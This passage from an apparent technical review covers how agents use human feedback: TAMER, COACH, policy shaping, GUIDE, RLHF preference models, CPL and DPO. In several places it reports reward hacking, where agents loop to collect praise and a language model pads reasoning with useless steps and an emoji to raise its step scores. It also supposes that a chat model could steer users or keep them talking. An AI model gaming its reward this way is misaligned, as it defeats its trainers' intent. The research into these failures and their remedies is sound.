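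They suspect that praise is again the cause. Every cell starts with a value of 0, and most rewards are positive, so the cells that the robot updates most often come to look best. These are the cells around it, so it stays nearby and updates them again. Meanwhile, the trainer can't reward moves next to the water because the robot never makes any, so the robot doesn't learn about the rewards that could lead it there.

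One possible remedy is to start with high predicted rewards everywhere, so that unfamiliar cells look attractive. But the robot would then explore for a long time against its trainer's wishes, and she might reasonably conclude that it wasn't responding to her feedback. Knox and Stone suggest a mildly optimistic starting value might work, but they did not test one.

Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, tried a different remedy in the same kind of 30-cell maze. The trainer steered the robot to the goal once. An algorithm then searched for rewards that would make this demonstration the best behaviour, and the agent used them as its initial model of the trainer. Agents that started this way needed less feedback and fewer steps at all four discount factors tested, from 0 to 0.99, and the benefit was largest at 0.99.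 At 0.9 and 0.99, they learned the shortest route in three or four trips, compared with five to eight for agents without a demonstration.

One of the researchers did all the training in that study, with ten sessions per setting. Between 61% and 82% of the researcher's feedback was negative, whereas other studies found mostly positive feedback. The experiment therefore shows that a demonstration can help an expert trainer, but it hardly tests the problem that praise causes for other trainers.

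The robots that planned locally performed about equally well in the continuing and episodic versions of the maze task. They may have been more stable in the continuing version. Of the robots that managed a perfect trip early in training, about a third later got worse in the continuing version, compared with 7 of 9 in the episodic version, but the difference was not significant.

Knox and Stone also reran the mountain car analysis as a continuing task, using the 19 recorded trainers and an algorithm with a similar local bias. The continuing version was better at every discount factor from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 it saved 153 steps per trip. Performance still peaked at γ = 0.7, fell steadily above that, and was especially poor above 0.9. At γ = 0.7, the car reached the goal 8.4 steps sooner than at γ = 0. That difference was not significant, but it does not support the idea that complete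 myopia is best, even with rewards recorded from people who were training myopic agents.

### Adding a way to fail

The original maze has only one way to end a trip, so punishing every move would work there. For their last experiment, Knox and Stone added a black pit, closer to the start than the water, that sent the robot back to the start. A far-sighted robot that receives only punishment in the episodic version should head for the pit, since that is the quickest way to end the trip.

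All the robots in this experiment had γ = 0.99. Each robot either swept the whole maze or planned locally, in either the episodic or the continuing version, and each combination had 14 to 16 trainers. The sweeping robots in the continuing version did best. They were far more likely to reach the water ten times than the sweeping robots in the episodic version (p < 0.0001).

In the episodic version, the robots that planned locally did better than those whose planning swept the whole maze (p = 0.04 for reaching the water ten times). Knox and Stone suspect that the weaker planner was less likely to find the positive circuits. If an agent is maximising the wrong thing, better planning can make its behaviour worse. The mountain car agents that drove well until they discovered how to circle had the same problem.

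### Small groups, small worlds and larger models

The strongest evidence for myopia in episodic tasks comes from groups of 7 to 10 people, and the obstacle test results come from nine successful robots. All the live experiments used the same maze, differing only in whether it had a pit, and the trainers had already steered the robot along the route themselves. Knox and Stone warn that a different task, interface or set of instructions could change the results. A later survey, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), asks whether VI-TAMER's trade-off between adaptability and a greater risk of exploiting the reward would also appear in more complex environments.

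The risk, at least, also appears in much larger systems. Developers sometimes train a language model to solve mathematics problems by having a second model score each step of its reasoning. These scores correspond to a trainer's key presses, and the standard method adds them up. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using both these scores and a reward for correct final answers. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, useless steps, and its accuracy was lower than with the reward for correct answers alone. In one example, when asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it produced a long list of steps that ended in single words and an emoji. The total score was 146 because every extra step added to it, including the emoji, which scored 0.20.

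One of their solutions is to subtract a threshold from each score and cap the result at 0. Acceptable steps then score 0 and bad steps score below 0, so adding unnecessary steps no longer raises the total. This is close to the condition that makes the discount factor irrelevant in Knox and colleagues' proof, where the best available action in every state has a reward of exactly 0.

The scores in that study came from automatically generated labels. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained their scoring model on human judgements of whether each step was correct, and found a similar problem. When they added up the scores, training collapsed almost immediately. The models learned to write high-scoring passages of general thinking without solving the problem. Training was much more stable when each step was judged by the lowest score from that point on instead of the sum.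 The models then performed about as well as models trained on checked final answers, after about 30% as many training steps.

These results show that adding up step-by-step approval can fail outside a 30-cell maze. But neither team compared different discount factors, and the lowest-score method still looks ahead, so we can't conclude from them that language models should be myopic. The more hopeful result, that a far-sighted agent can learn the goal behind its trainer's rewards, still depends largely on the 19 successful robots in the continuing maze. Knox and Stone recommended myopic learning for practical applications at the time and far-sighted learning as a subject for research.

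## Trials of agents that read the same feedback differently

Besides choosing how far ahead an agent looks, its designer must choose what the agent does with each signal. The agent can store the signal as a prediction, use it once to adjust the policy, count it as a vote, or add it to a programmed reward. Researchers have compared these approaches using both real and simulated trainers. Simulated trainers are cheaper and more consistent, but researchers must decide in advance what their signals mean, and that decision can determine which agent performs best.

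### How COACH uses a signal

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) does not model the trainer. MacGlashan and colleagues based it on actor-critic methods, in which one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected each one turned out. On average, this estimate equals the action's advantage. If a trainer's feedback already resembles the advantage, it can replace the critic's estimate.

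The policy has adjustable parameters θ. When the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, COACH changes them by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is a small step size, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction of parameter change that raises the action's probability fastest. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. The update divides by π(s, a) because the agent takes likely actions more often and would otherwise update them too much.

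Suppose an agent in the corridor has one score for forward and one for back, both 0, and chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its score. With α = 0.05, a signal of +1 for stepping forward raises the forward score by 0.025 and lowers the back score by the same amount, so the probability of stepping forward rises from 50% to about 51.2%. If that probability had been 90%, the same signal would have raised it only to about 90.1%.

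If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the average update points towards a higher return. The policy then converges to a local optimum, where no small change to its parameters would improve it, though a very different policy might still be better. The trainer can instead send the current policy's action values, which differ from the advantages by the same amount for every action in a state. That amount cancels out of the average update because the action probabilities always add up to 1.

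This guarantee asks more of the trainer than greedy choice does, because the sizes of her signals matter as well as their order.

The version for live training adds a delay and an eligibility trace. The delay credits each signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. The trace is a running total of the directions for past actions, with older entries multiplied at each step by a number λ below 1. Each signal adjusts the policy along the whole trace, so it also affects earlier decisions. On a robot that acts every 33 milliseconds, an action's share of the credit halves in under half a second if λ = 0.95 and in almost four minutes if λ = 0.9999.

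### Three simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns action values by adding up rewards, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The agent had to cross a grid of 8 by 5 cells. It received +5 for reaching the goal and −1 for each of the six cells on the direct route.

The first simulated trainer sent only these task rewards. The second also gave +1 for every move that matched an optimal policy. The third sent the exact advantage of each action under the learner's current policy. The researchers ran each combination 99 times.

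| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task rewards | Learned fastest | Could fail to learn | Poor with λ = 0; reasonable with λ = 0.9 |
| +1 for optimal moves | Failed, because it avoided ending the trial | Best | Slightly slower than TAMER |
| Current advantage | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

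MacGlashan and colleagues chose each kind of feedback to suit one of the learners. The third trainer also reads the learner's probabilities directly, which no person can do. The table therefore shows how much a learner's performance suffers when it misreads the feedback, but not which reading fits people. The virtual dog experiment gave only partial support to reading people's feedback as the advantage. The best argument for COACH here is that it learned successfully from all three trainers, although it needed a different eligibility trace for the first.

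TAMER may also have been at a disadvantage. The simplified version in this test adds α times each signal to a stored score, so old signals keep their full influence, whereas under TAMER's usual rule their influence fades. This difference matters most when the feedback changes with the learner's policy.

### Five behaviours on a robot

The same researchers then trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to respond to a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The trainer used a Nintendo Wii controller to send rewards of +1, −1 or +4. The +4 reward used the long trace, so it could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

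COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near
- back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder

TAMER learned the first three. For the fourth, the trainer taught the robot about each object separately, and TAMER lost some of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. For the fifth, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then gave one large reward for the whole trip, but TAMER has no way to credit such a long sequence.

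MacGlashan and colleagues also constructed a case in which praise made TAMER abandon a correct action. They first taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many quick presses of the reward button that added up to a large signal. They then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single press of the reward button it drove forward. If TAMER predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving, for example, a label of 1 would lower the prediction for staying and could take it below the prediction for moving.

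In this case, TAMER erred by treating the number of presses as an amount, when the last press only meant "yes". The trainer's judgement was correct, so a lack of foresight did not cause the error. A trainer's signals can rank actions correctly on each occasion and still mislead an agent that compares their sizes across occasions.

The robot trial had a single trainer, one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave larger rewards for larger improvements and fewer rewards for behaviour the robot had mastered. This is exactly the style of feedback that COACH assumes, and an untrained person might not have got the same results from either algorithm.

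### Feedback as a vote

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, propose not converting feedback into rewards or values at all. Their algorithm, Advise, instead works out how likely each action is to be right from the trainer's "right" and "wrong" labels and her accuracy, C. An agent that also learns from a programmed reward has its own probability for each action. As Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey, Advise multiplies the two:

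π(s, a) = P_q(a) P_c(a) / Σ P_q(a′) P_c(a′)

P_q comes from the agent's own learning, P_c comes from the labels, and the sum runs over all the available actions.

Suppose an agent, going by its own experience, would step back 70% of the time and forward 30%, and its trainer labels correctly 80% of the time. She has marked forward "right" once and back "wrong" once, so P_c is 0.8 for forward and 0.2 for back. Multiplying these by the agent's own probabilities gives 0.24 for forward and 0.14 for back, so the agent now steps forward 63% of the time. If she had given no labels, both values of P_c would be 0.5 and the agent would still step back 70% of the time.

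The labels never enter the agent's estimate of its return, so praise can't create a positive circuit. But the formula treats the trainer's mistakes as independent. With C = 0.8, ten more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give an action about a 99.9999% probability of being right. Someone who misunderstands the task can easily give ten wrong labels in a row, and the agent's own experience would then have almost no effect on its choice.

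Agents must also interpret a trainer's silence. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which Thomas Cederborg and his co-workers told some trainers that a Pac-Man agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take silence as disapproval. The instructions changed what trainers meant by silence, and the agent did well only if its interpretation matched their meaning.

### Adding human reward to a programmed reward

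If human reward estimates long-term value, an agent that also has a programmed reward should use the human reward to choose actions and leave the programmed reward unchanged. If human reward is a reward like any other, the agent should add it to the programmed one. Knox and Stone compared these two options and six others in the mountain car task in 2010.

They took the reward models, Ĥ, of two real trainers from their earlier study, one typical and the other the best of the 19. The models stayed fixed while a Sarsa agent learned from the programmed reward of −1 per step. Each run lasted 500 trips, and each result comes from at least 30 runs. The table describes agents that began with low estimates of their return, because most of the methods did better with them.

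| How the agent used Ĥ | Total reward over 500 trips |
|---|---|
| Added it to the action values, only when choosing an action | Best with both models |
| Let TAMER choose the action some of the time | Second best |
| Added it to the programmed reward | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Added it to the action values everywhere, including in learning | Better than Sarsa alone |
| Used it as the starting estimate of the action values | Small, inconsistent gain |
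| Used the best prediction in each state as a shaping potential | Least effect of all |
| Offered TAMER's choice as an extra action | Gain with one model, loss with the other |
| Added it to the description of the state and action | Worse than Sarsa alone |

The two methods that steered the agent's choice of action performed best, as expected if trainers' rewards estimate long-term value. In later tests that included a second task, Knox and Stone again found that steering the choice worked better than altering what the agent learned from.

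The details fit a weaker version of the view that human rewards estimate long-term value. Using Ĥ as the initial estimate of the action values, which takes that view literally, barely helped. The models seem to have ranked actions usefully but not to have predicted returns on the right scale. The failure of the shaping potential also fits, because a potential has to measure how good each state is. Knox and Stone infer that human reward may carry little information about the quality of states, but they add that these people had trained TAMER agents, which would not have used such information.

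In the top three methods, the influence of Ĥ also shrank by 2% after every trip, leaving about 13% after 100 trips. The four worst methods had no such schedule, so part of the top three's advantage may come from letting the trainer's influence fade, regardless of what her signals mean.

Adding human reward to the programmed reward did no obvious harm here, despite the danger of positive circuits. The sizes of the rewards may explain this. The predictions of human reward lay between −1 and 1, and the programmed reward was −1 per step. If the agent multiplies the predictions by a weight below 1, no step's total reward can exceed zero, so the agent can't gain reward by driving in circles. A larger weight could create a positive circuit at first, but it would eventually disappear as the weight fades.

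### Deep TAMER and Deep COACH

These early agents relied on simple models and hand-made descriptions of the task. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the linear model with a neural network that learned from screen images of the Atari game Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session, giving roughly 1,000 feedback signals.

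On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine trainers trained an agent that bowled better than they did. Five other people trained ordinary TAMER agents from the same images, and those agents learned nothing useful. Programs that learned from the game score also made no progress in 15 minutes, and several of them had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. The result shows that people can judge play that they can't match. Both versions of TAMER choose actions greedily, though, so the trial compares two kinds of model and doesn't test different ways of interpreting the feedback.

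*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH and compared the result with Deep TAMER in Minecraft. In one task the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room, and in the other, patrol the room's edge clockwise. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals.

Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the block reliably within a few episodes. On the patrol task, Deep COACH kept moving around the room with occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER stopped often and in some runs permanently forgot what it had learned. Two of the paper's authors trained the agents, completing five runs of the block task and three of the patrol task. They knew how each algorithm would respond to them, and Arumugam and colleagues leave tests with inexperienced users to future work.

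### Live ratings in a far-sighted agent

All of these results are compatible with the advice not to sum human reward over time. But in *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) did sum it in a larger experiment, and reported substantial gains. They recruited 50 people who knew nothing about the tasks or algorithms. Each person rated an agent continuously by moving the mouse over a scale. The agent shifted each rating back by one or two seconds, added it to the programmed reward, and maximised the total over time with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

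Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on three tasks: a version of Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek in which the agent had to catch another player. They compared it with an improved Deep TAMER and with DDPG and SAC, which learned only from the programmed reward.

GUIDE learned from human guidance for ten minutes, then from a model of the trainer's ratings for another ten. It was only slightly ahead in Bowling, but in the other two tasks its success rate was up to 30% higher than that of DDPG, the algorithm it is built on. Averaged over all 50 trainers, GUIDE beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

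In Knox and Stone's episodic maze, far-sighted agents did badly because they could earn more by collecting praise than by finishing. GUIDE's maze tasks are also episodic, but they subtract 1 at every step. Ratings run from −1 to 1, so a step that doesn't reach the treasure earns at most zero in total, and an agent can't gain reward by looping. This penalty works like the 1 subtracted from the corridor trainer's ratings. In Bowling, a game always has ten rolls, so an agent can't prolong it to collect more praise.

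Zhang and colleagues describe their method as interactive reward shaping. The ratings are not differences in potential, so the proof by Ng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. But if a trainer's ratings equalled the optimal advantage, an optimal policy would remain optimal, because it would gain nothing from the ratings and every other policy would gain nothing or lose. Adding Q* to the reward can change which policy is best, since it can create positive circuits.

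Shaping of this kind helps most before the agent first finds the treasure, because a trainer can immediately approve of exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE's agents were uncovering the maze faster than agents without a trainer. The programmed reward still defines success, and the agent's look-ahead connects the trainer's feedback to that reward.

The gain over DDPG is good evidence that real people's ratings can help a far-sighted agent. The gain over Deep TAMER is harder to interpret because the Deep TAMER agents received button presses instead of ratings on a continuous scale, had no programmed reward, used a different rule for delays, and did not look ahead. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues did not test an agent with GUIDE's ratings and rewards but γ = 0, which would have isolated the effect of looking ahead.

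### Ratings that drift

GUIDE's model of the trainer assumes that she always gives the same behaviour the same rating. The Duke University laboratory that built GUIDE later checked this in *Pref-GUIDE*, using the recordings of the same 50 people. Nearly identical clips from different times in a session often had very different ratings. The researchers think that people praise exploration early on and expect results later. COACH's account of feedback predicts such a shift, but inattention would also make ratings inconsistent.

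To address this, the method compares ratings only within windows of ten, about five seconds of training. Suppose a trainer first gives 0.6 for exploring and 0.2 for standing still, and later gives 0 and −0.4. A model trained on the raw numbers would learn that standing still early on was better than exploring later. Comparisons within each window preserve her view that exploring is better. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the method counts them as equal.

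The researchers trained a new reward model on these comparisons and let the agents continue without a person, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in the other tasks. With data from the 15 people who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, the new models beat GUIDE's in all three tasks. With data from all 50 people, they fell slightly below GUIDE's in the treasure hunt. A version in which the 50 people's models voted on each comparison did best in every task, and in the two maze tasks it also beat a reward that experts had designed by hand.

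The experiment used real ratings, but nobody gave feedback while the new models were in use, so no trainer could react to a loophole. The results support using the order of nearby ratings rather than their exact size. They don't show how far ahead an agent should look, because the agents in every condition were far-sighted.

### Interventions as comparisons of value

Recent work on robot arms often replaces ratings with interventions, in which a person takes the controls when the robot is about to fail. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats an intervention as evidence about action values. The robot receives a programmed reward for finishing and a small penalty for each step. When a person steps in, the algorithm lowers the estimated values of up to ten actions taken just before the intervention, so that on average they are at least one step's penalty below the value of a reference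 action learned from successful human control.

This method treats human feedback as information about long-term value and combines it with a far-sighted agent. The person's judgement changes the estimate of what an action leads to, but not the reward. In five real tasks, including unscrewing a bottle cap and inserting a plug, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, and its final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%. It learned more efficiently overall than three earlier systems. Those systems also differ in other ways, such as how closely the robot must stick to human actions, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to how the method interprets interventions.

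## Preference data: do people judge by outcomes so far or by long-term value?

A person who finds it hard to score single actions can instead watch two short clips of behaviour and say which is better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of such comparisons to the assumption that people find them easier than absolute scores. In the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, a function that scores each action, so that the clips people preferred score higher. They then train an agent to collect as much of the predicted reward as it can.

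To fit the reward model, developers have to assume how raters compare clips. Raters might add up what the agent achieves in each clip, or they might judge how well its actions set it up for what comes next. If raters look ahead, the fitted scores already include expected future reward, and an agent that adds up those scores counts that reward twice.

### Two models of a preference

Researchers call each clip a segment, written σ. Both of the main models give each segment a score and turn the difference into a probability that the rater prefers σ₁ to σ₂:

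P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = logistic(score(σ₁) − score(σ₂)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. The models differ in the score:

- Partial return: score(σ) = Σ r(s, a), the sum of the rewards within the segment.
- Regret: score(σ) = −Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = Σ A*(s, a), the sum of the optimal advantages. The regret is this sum with its sign reversed, so it is 0 if every step was optimal and positive otherwise.

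When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the values of the states in the middle cancel, and

regret(σ) = V*(start) − [Σ r(s, a) + V*(end)].

The regret model therefore counts the rewards collected, and also how good the agent's position was at the start and at the end.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two paths in a grid where every step has a reward of −1. Each path is two steps long, so both have a partial return of −2. Both steps on the first path are optimal, so its regret is 0. Both steps on the second path lead away from the goal and waste two moves each, as in the corridor, so its regret is 4. The partial return model predicts that raters will split evenly, while the regret model predicts that 98% will choose the first path.

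The partial return and regret models can also favour opposite segments. Partial return favours a car speeding towards a wall over one that has just escaped a crash with a scrape, because the first has lost nothing yet and the second has lost a little. Regret favours the second car. Partial return also favours buying a lottery ticket that wins, while regret counts the purchase as a bad decision.

In some tasks the choice of model hardly matters. If two segments start in the same state and run to the end of a task with no chance events, the models make the same prediction. Metz and colleagues also found that regret was close to the negative of summed reward in simulated walking tasks, where an expert program assigned about the same value to the start and end of most segments.

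### Fifty people judge a delivery van

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) recruited participants through Mechanical Turk to find out which model describes people better. Participants saw a van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gained 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and a cell could also contain a coin (+1) or a roadblock (−1). Participants learned these amounts as sums of money, practised on small maps, and drove the van twice on the real one.

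Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model's predictions of these preferences by cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability given to the actual answer). Giving each answer a 50% probability results in a loss of 0.69. The partial return model had a loss of 0.62, and the regret model had a loss of 0.57.

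Regret therefore improved on guessing by almost twice as much as partial return, but neither model predicted individual answers well. Regret's loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the typical answer a probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

When the researchers held the difference in collected reward fixed, people still favoured the van whose position had improved more, with correlations of at least 0.3. This is better evidence of foresight than the garden experiments, because nobody showed the participants a route and the researchers had designed the map to make the best route hard to find. But a rater can see which van ended nearer its destination, and may favour it without working out the rest of the trip.

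Knox and colleagues then fitted reward functions to the preferences under each model and computed the best behaviour for each reward function. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often.

The result for partial return depended on a second round of comparisons, which the researchers collected solely to improve its performance. Without them, the van trained with partial return drove worse than one that moved at random. A likely reason is that comparisons of summed rewards can't determine the zero point of the scale. Adding 2 to every reward doesn't change the difference in partial return between two segments of equal length, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But a step that had a reward of -1 now has a reward of +1, and an agent that maximises the total will avoid the goal.

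Regret-based preferences seem to be more informative even when people judge exactly as the model assumes. On 100 randomly generated delivery maps, the researchers used each model to generate preferences and then to learn from them. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour on more of the maps at every dataset size.

### Changing what raters compare

People can switch from one way of judging to the other. In further experiments, mostly with the delivery van, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2025) tried three ways to influence how people judged. They showed each segment's partial return or regret beside it, trained people to calculate one of these numbers, or changed only the question they asked.

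| Intervention | Moved people towards partial return? | Moved people towards regret? |
|---|---|---|
| Display the number | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then test them on the same task | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then test them on a different task | Yes | No |
| Change the question | Yes, slightly | Slightly, but not significantly |

Displaying the numbers is impractical outside an experiment because it requires access to the true rewards. Changing the question is much easier. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage preferences based on partial return, people were asked which path had better immediate outcomes. To encourage preferences based on regret, they were asked which path reflected better decision-making.

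The training towards regret may have failed on the new task because it was tiring, and participants in that group did report more trouble concentrating. It also had less room to shift their preferences, because untrained people's preferences already matched regret more closely than the preferences of people trained in partial return matched partial return. People therefore seem to judge by long-term value by default in these grids, though each group in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people.

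One version had tunnels that moved the van to a random place, which let the researchers separate the quality of a decision from the luck that followed. They asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", expecting people to consider where the van had ended up, including by luck. Instead, the question moved answers significantly towards regret, which leaves luck out. Designers can influence what raters compare, but a question may not have the effect they intended.

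### What the reward model has learned

Both models use the same fitting procedure, which finds a function g(s, a) whose sums over the two segments best predict the preferences. If raters compare partial returns, g estimates the reward, but if they compare regrets, it estimates A*, even if the developers call it a reward.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point to an early sign that people judge by long-term value. Paul Christiano and colleagues, who popularised the partial return model in 2017, found that their fitted reward functions reflected rewards the agent had yet to receive.

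Preferences between segments of equal length don't determine the zero point of these estimates. In the corridor, a model that gives 1.5 and −0.5 could fit the preferences as well as one that gives the true advantages, 0 and −2. A greedy agent would act the same with either model, but with the first, an agent that maximizes the sum of the scores could keep gaining by repeating a loop whose scores add up to more than zero.

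Choosing greedily is therefore the right way to use such a model. Summing is a mistake, but often a harmless one, because the two methods agree whenever the best score in every state is 0. Knox and colleagues simulated 1,080 runs in which agents learned from only 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences, some with random errors. Even so, greedy and summing agents performed equally well in 93% of the runs. In nearly all the others, the total score of the best loop predicted which agent would do better.

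When a segment reaches the end of the task early, developers can reduce the risk by filling the remaining steps with a final state in which nothing more happens and every reward is 0. This gives the scale a reference point. In 30 grid worlds, it brought the best score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

In 100 grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm that summed the estimated advantages as rewards needed less experience than one given the true reward, because each step's score already indicated which way to go. An agent that always picks the action with the highest score needs no further learning. All the preferences came from simulated raters who followed the regret model, so the runs show what happens if people judge that way but don't test whether they do.

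### Chat replies as single decisions

Developers of chat models show raters two replies to the same conversation and ask which is better. They fit a reward model to the raters' choices and then adjust the chat model so that its replies score highly. Knox and colleagues list ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2 among the systems trained this way. A conversation can have many turns, but the training treats each reply as a separate decision and ignores what follows, which amounts to setting γ = 0.

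This choice is odd if the scores are rewards, since an agent is supposed to accumulate rewards over the whole task. The data give no reason for it either, because each segment is a single reply. Its partial return is just that reply's reward, so the fitted model is the same for any γ. If the scores are instead estimates of A*, picking the reply with the highest score is correct at any discount factor, and the developers' code would stay the same.

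On this reading, chat models learn much as TAMER does, from people who have already considered where a reply will lead. But the success of chat models doesn't show that the reading is right. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the preference models effectively disappear when each segment is a single decision. A rater who thinks about the rest of the conversation therefore produces the same kind of data as one who thinks only about the current reply. Some of the evidence about which kind of rater is typical is discouraging.

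The action here is the whole reply. A language model writes it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers often treat the writing as a sequential task of its own. In the method used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the reward is 0 for every token except the last, whose reward is the score of the complete reply. The training algorithm therefore has to account for later rewards within the reply, because the next token's reward alone would give no guidance until the end. It does not account for rewards from later replies. The person reacts only once the reply is complete, so γ = 0 applies between turns, not between tokens.

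The distinction would matter more if developers added up reply scores over a conversation. Raters compare replies to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the scores of all replies to one prompt would leave every predicted preference unchanged. Such offsets wouldn't affect a model that picks the best reply to each prompt, but a model that maximizes the sum of scores could learn to steer people towards prompts with high offsets, or to keep them talking.

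### Learning the policy without a reward model

If the fitted scores are advantages, the second stage of RLHF is unnecessary. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the separate reward model as well. Their method, CPL, uses a variant of reinforcement learning that gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A number α, the temperature, sets the size of the bonus. With this bonus, the optimal policy determines the optimal advantage:

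A*(s, a) = α log π*(a|s).

An action that the optimal policy takes almost every time has an advantage near 0, and one that it rarely takes has a very negative advantage. Putting this into the regret model gives each segment the score

score(σ) = Σ γᵗ α log π(a|s).

CPL adjusts the policy π until these scores predict the preferences as well as possible, which is ordinary supervised learning.

Suppose a rater prefers two steps forward in the corridor to two steps back, with α = 1 and no discounting. A policy that steps forward half the time in every cell gives this preference a probability of 50%. One that steps forward 90% of the time gives it about 99%, because the scores differ by 2 log(0.9/0.1), or about 4.4. Fitting the preference therefore makes the agent step forward more often. The arbitrary constant is also no longer a problem, because the action probabilities in each state must add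 up to 1.

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot-arm tasks, mainly against P-IQL, which learns a reward function and then a policy. With descriptions of the scene as input and one comparison for every two segments, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With images as input and the same ratio of comparisons to segments, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally well on most tasks. CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for P-IQL, and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

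The preferences in those tests came from a program that estimated regret, which suits CPL's assumption. With 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping robots, the results were mixed. CPL scored 109.1 on one hopping dataset, where P-IQL scored 88.6, but 48.3 on one walking dataset, where P-IQL scored 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences didn't follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

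Hejna and colleagues also connect the regret model to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to fine-tune language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. They show that DPO is the special case of CPL in which the two segments start from the same state and each consist of one action, as with two replies to one prompt.

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) keep the regret model but question how CPL applies it. CPL treats the data as if the optimal policy had produced them. If a segment contains a sensible first move followed by blunders, CPL can therefore mistake the effects of the blunders for bad luck. They call this problem likelihood mismatch, and define regret as the gap between what the optimal policy would have achieved and what the policy that produced the segment achieves. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous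 Feedback* (2025), on safe learning from recorded data, also builds on CPL and its regret model.

In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) apply the revised definition to each step of a language model's reasoning. They argue that a person who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares that continuation with what the writer could have done instead. Their method, RePO, adds a term to DPO's score that measures how far the later steps depart from the optimal policy.

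On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had a length-adjusted win rate of 36.6% after RePO training and 23.9% after DPO. RePO's advantage over KTO, a method based on how people weigh gains and losses, was much less consistent. A 4-billion-parameter model solved 67.4% of the problems in the MATH benchmark after KTO training, 65.5% after RePO and 56.7% after DPO.

These results support RePO as a training method, but they provide little evidence about how people judge. The chat preferences came from a synthetic dataset. For the mathematics, the researchers ranked solutions with correct final answers above those with wrong ones, so no rater had to imagine how an unfinished solution would continue. Kim and colleagues base their account of human judgement on earlier research in psychology.

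### When the rater's forecast is wrong

The regret model assumes that raters can tell optimal behaviour from suboptimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of raters with less expertise. In their later paper, they call regret a better description of human preferences than partial return, but not a universal one.

Marklund and Van Roy show how a rater's false belief can mislead the learner. In their example, a robot in a grid has to reach a treasure quickly. The left edge is a dead end, but the rater thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She therefore prefers a segment that heads for the left edge. A learner that has a correct model of the grid, and assumes the rater does too, can explain her preference only by inferring a large reward on the left.

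They propose a different score, the bootstrapped return:

score(σ) = Σ r(s, a) + V(end).

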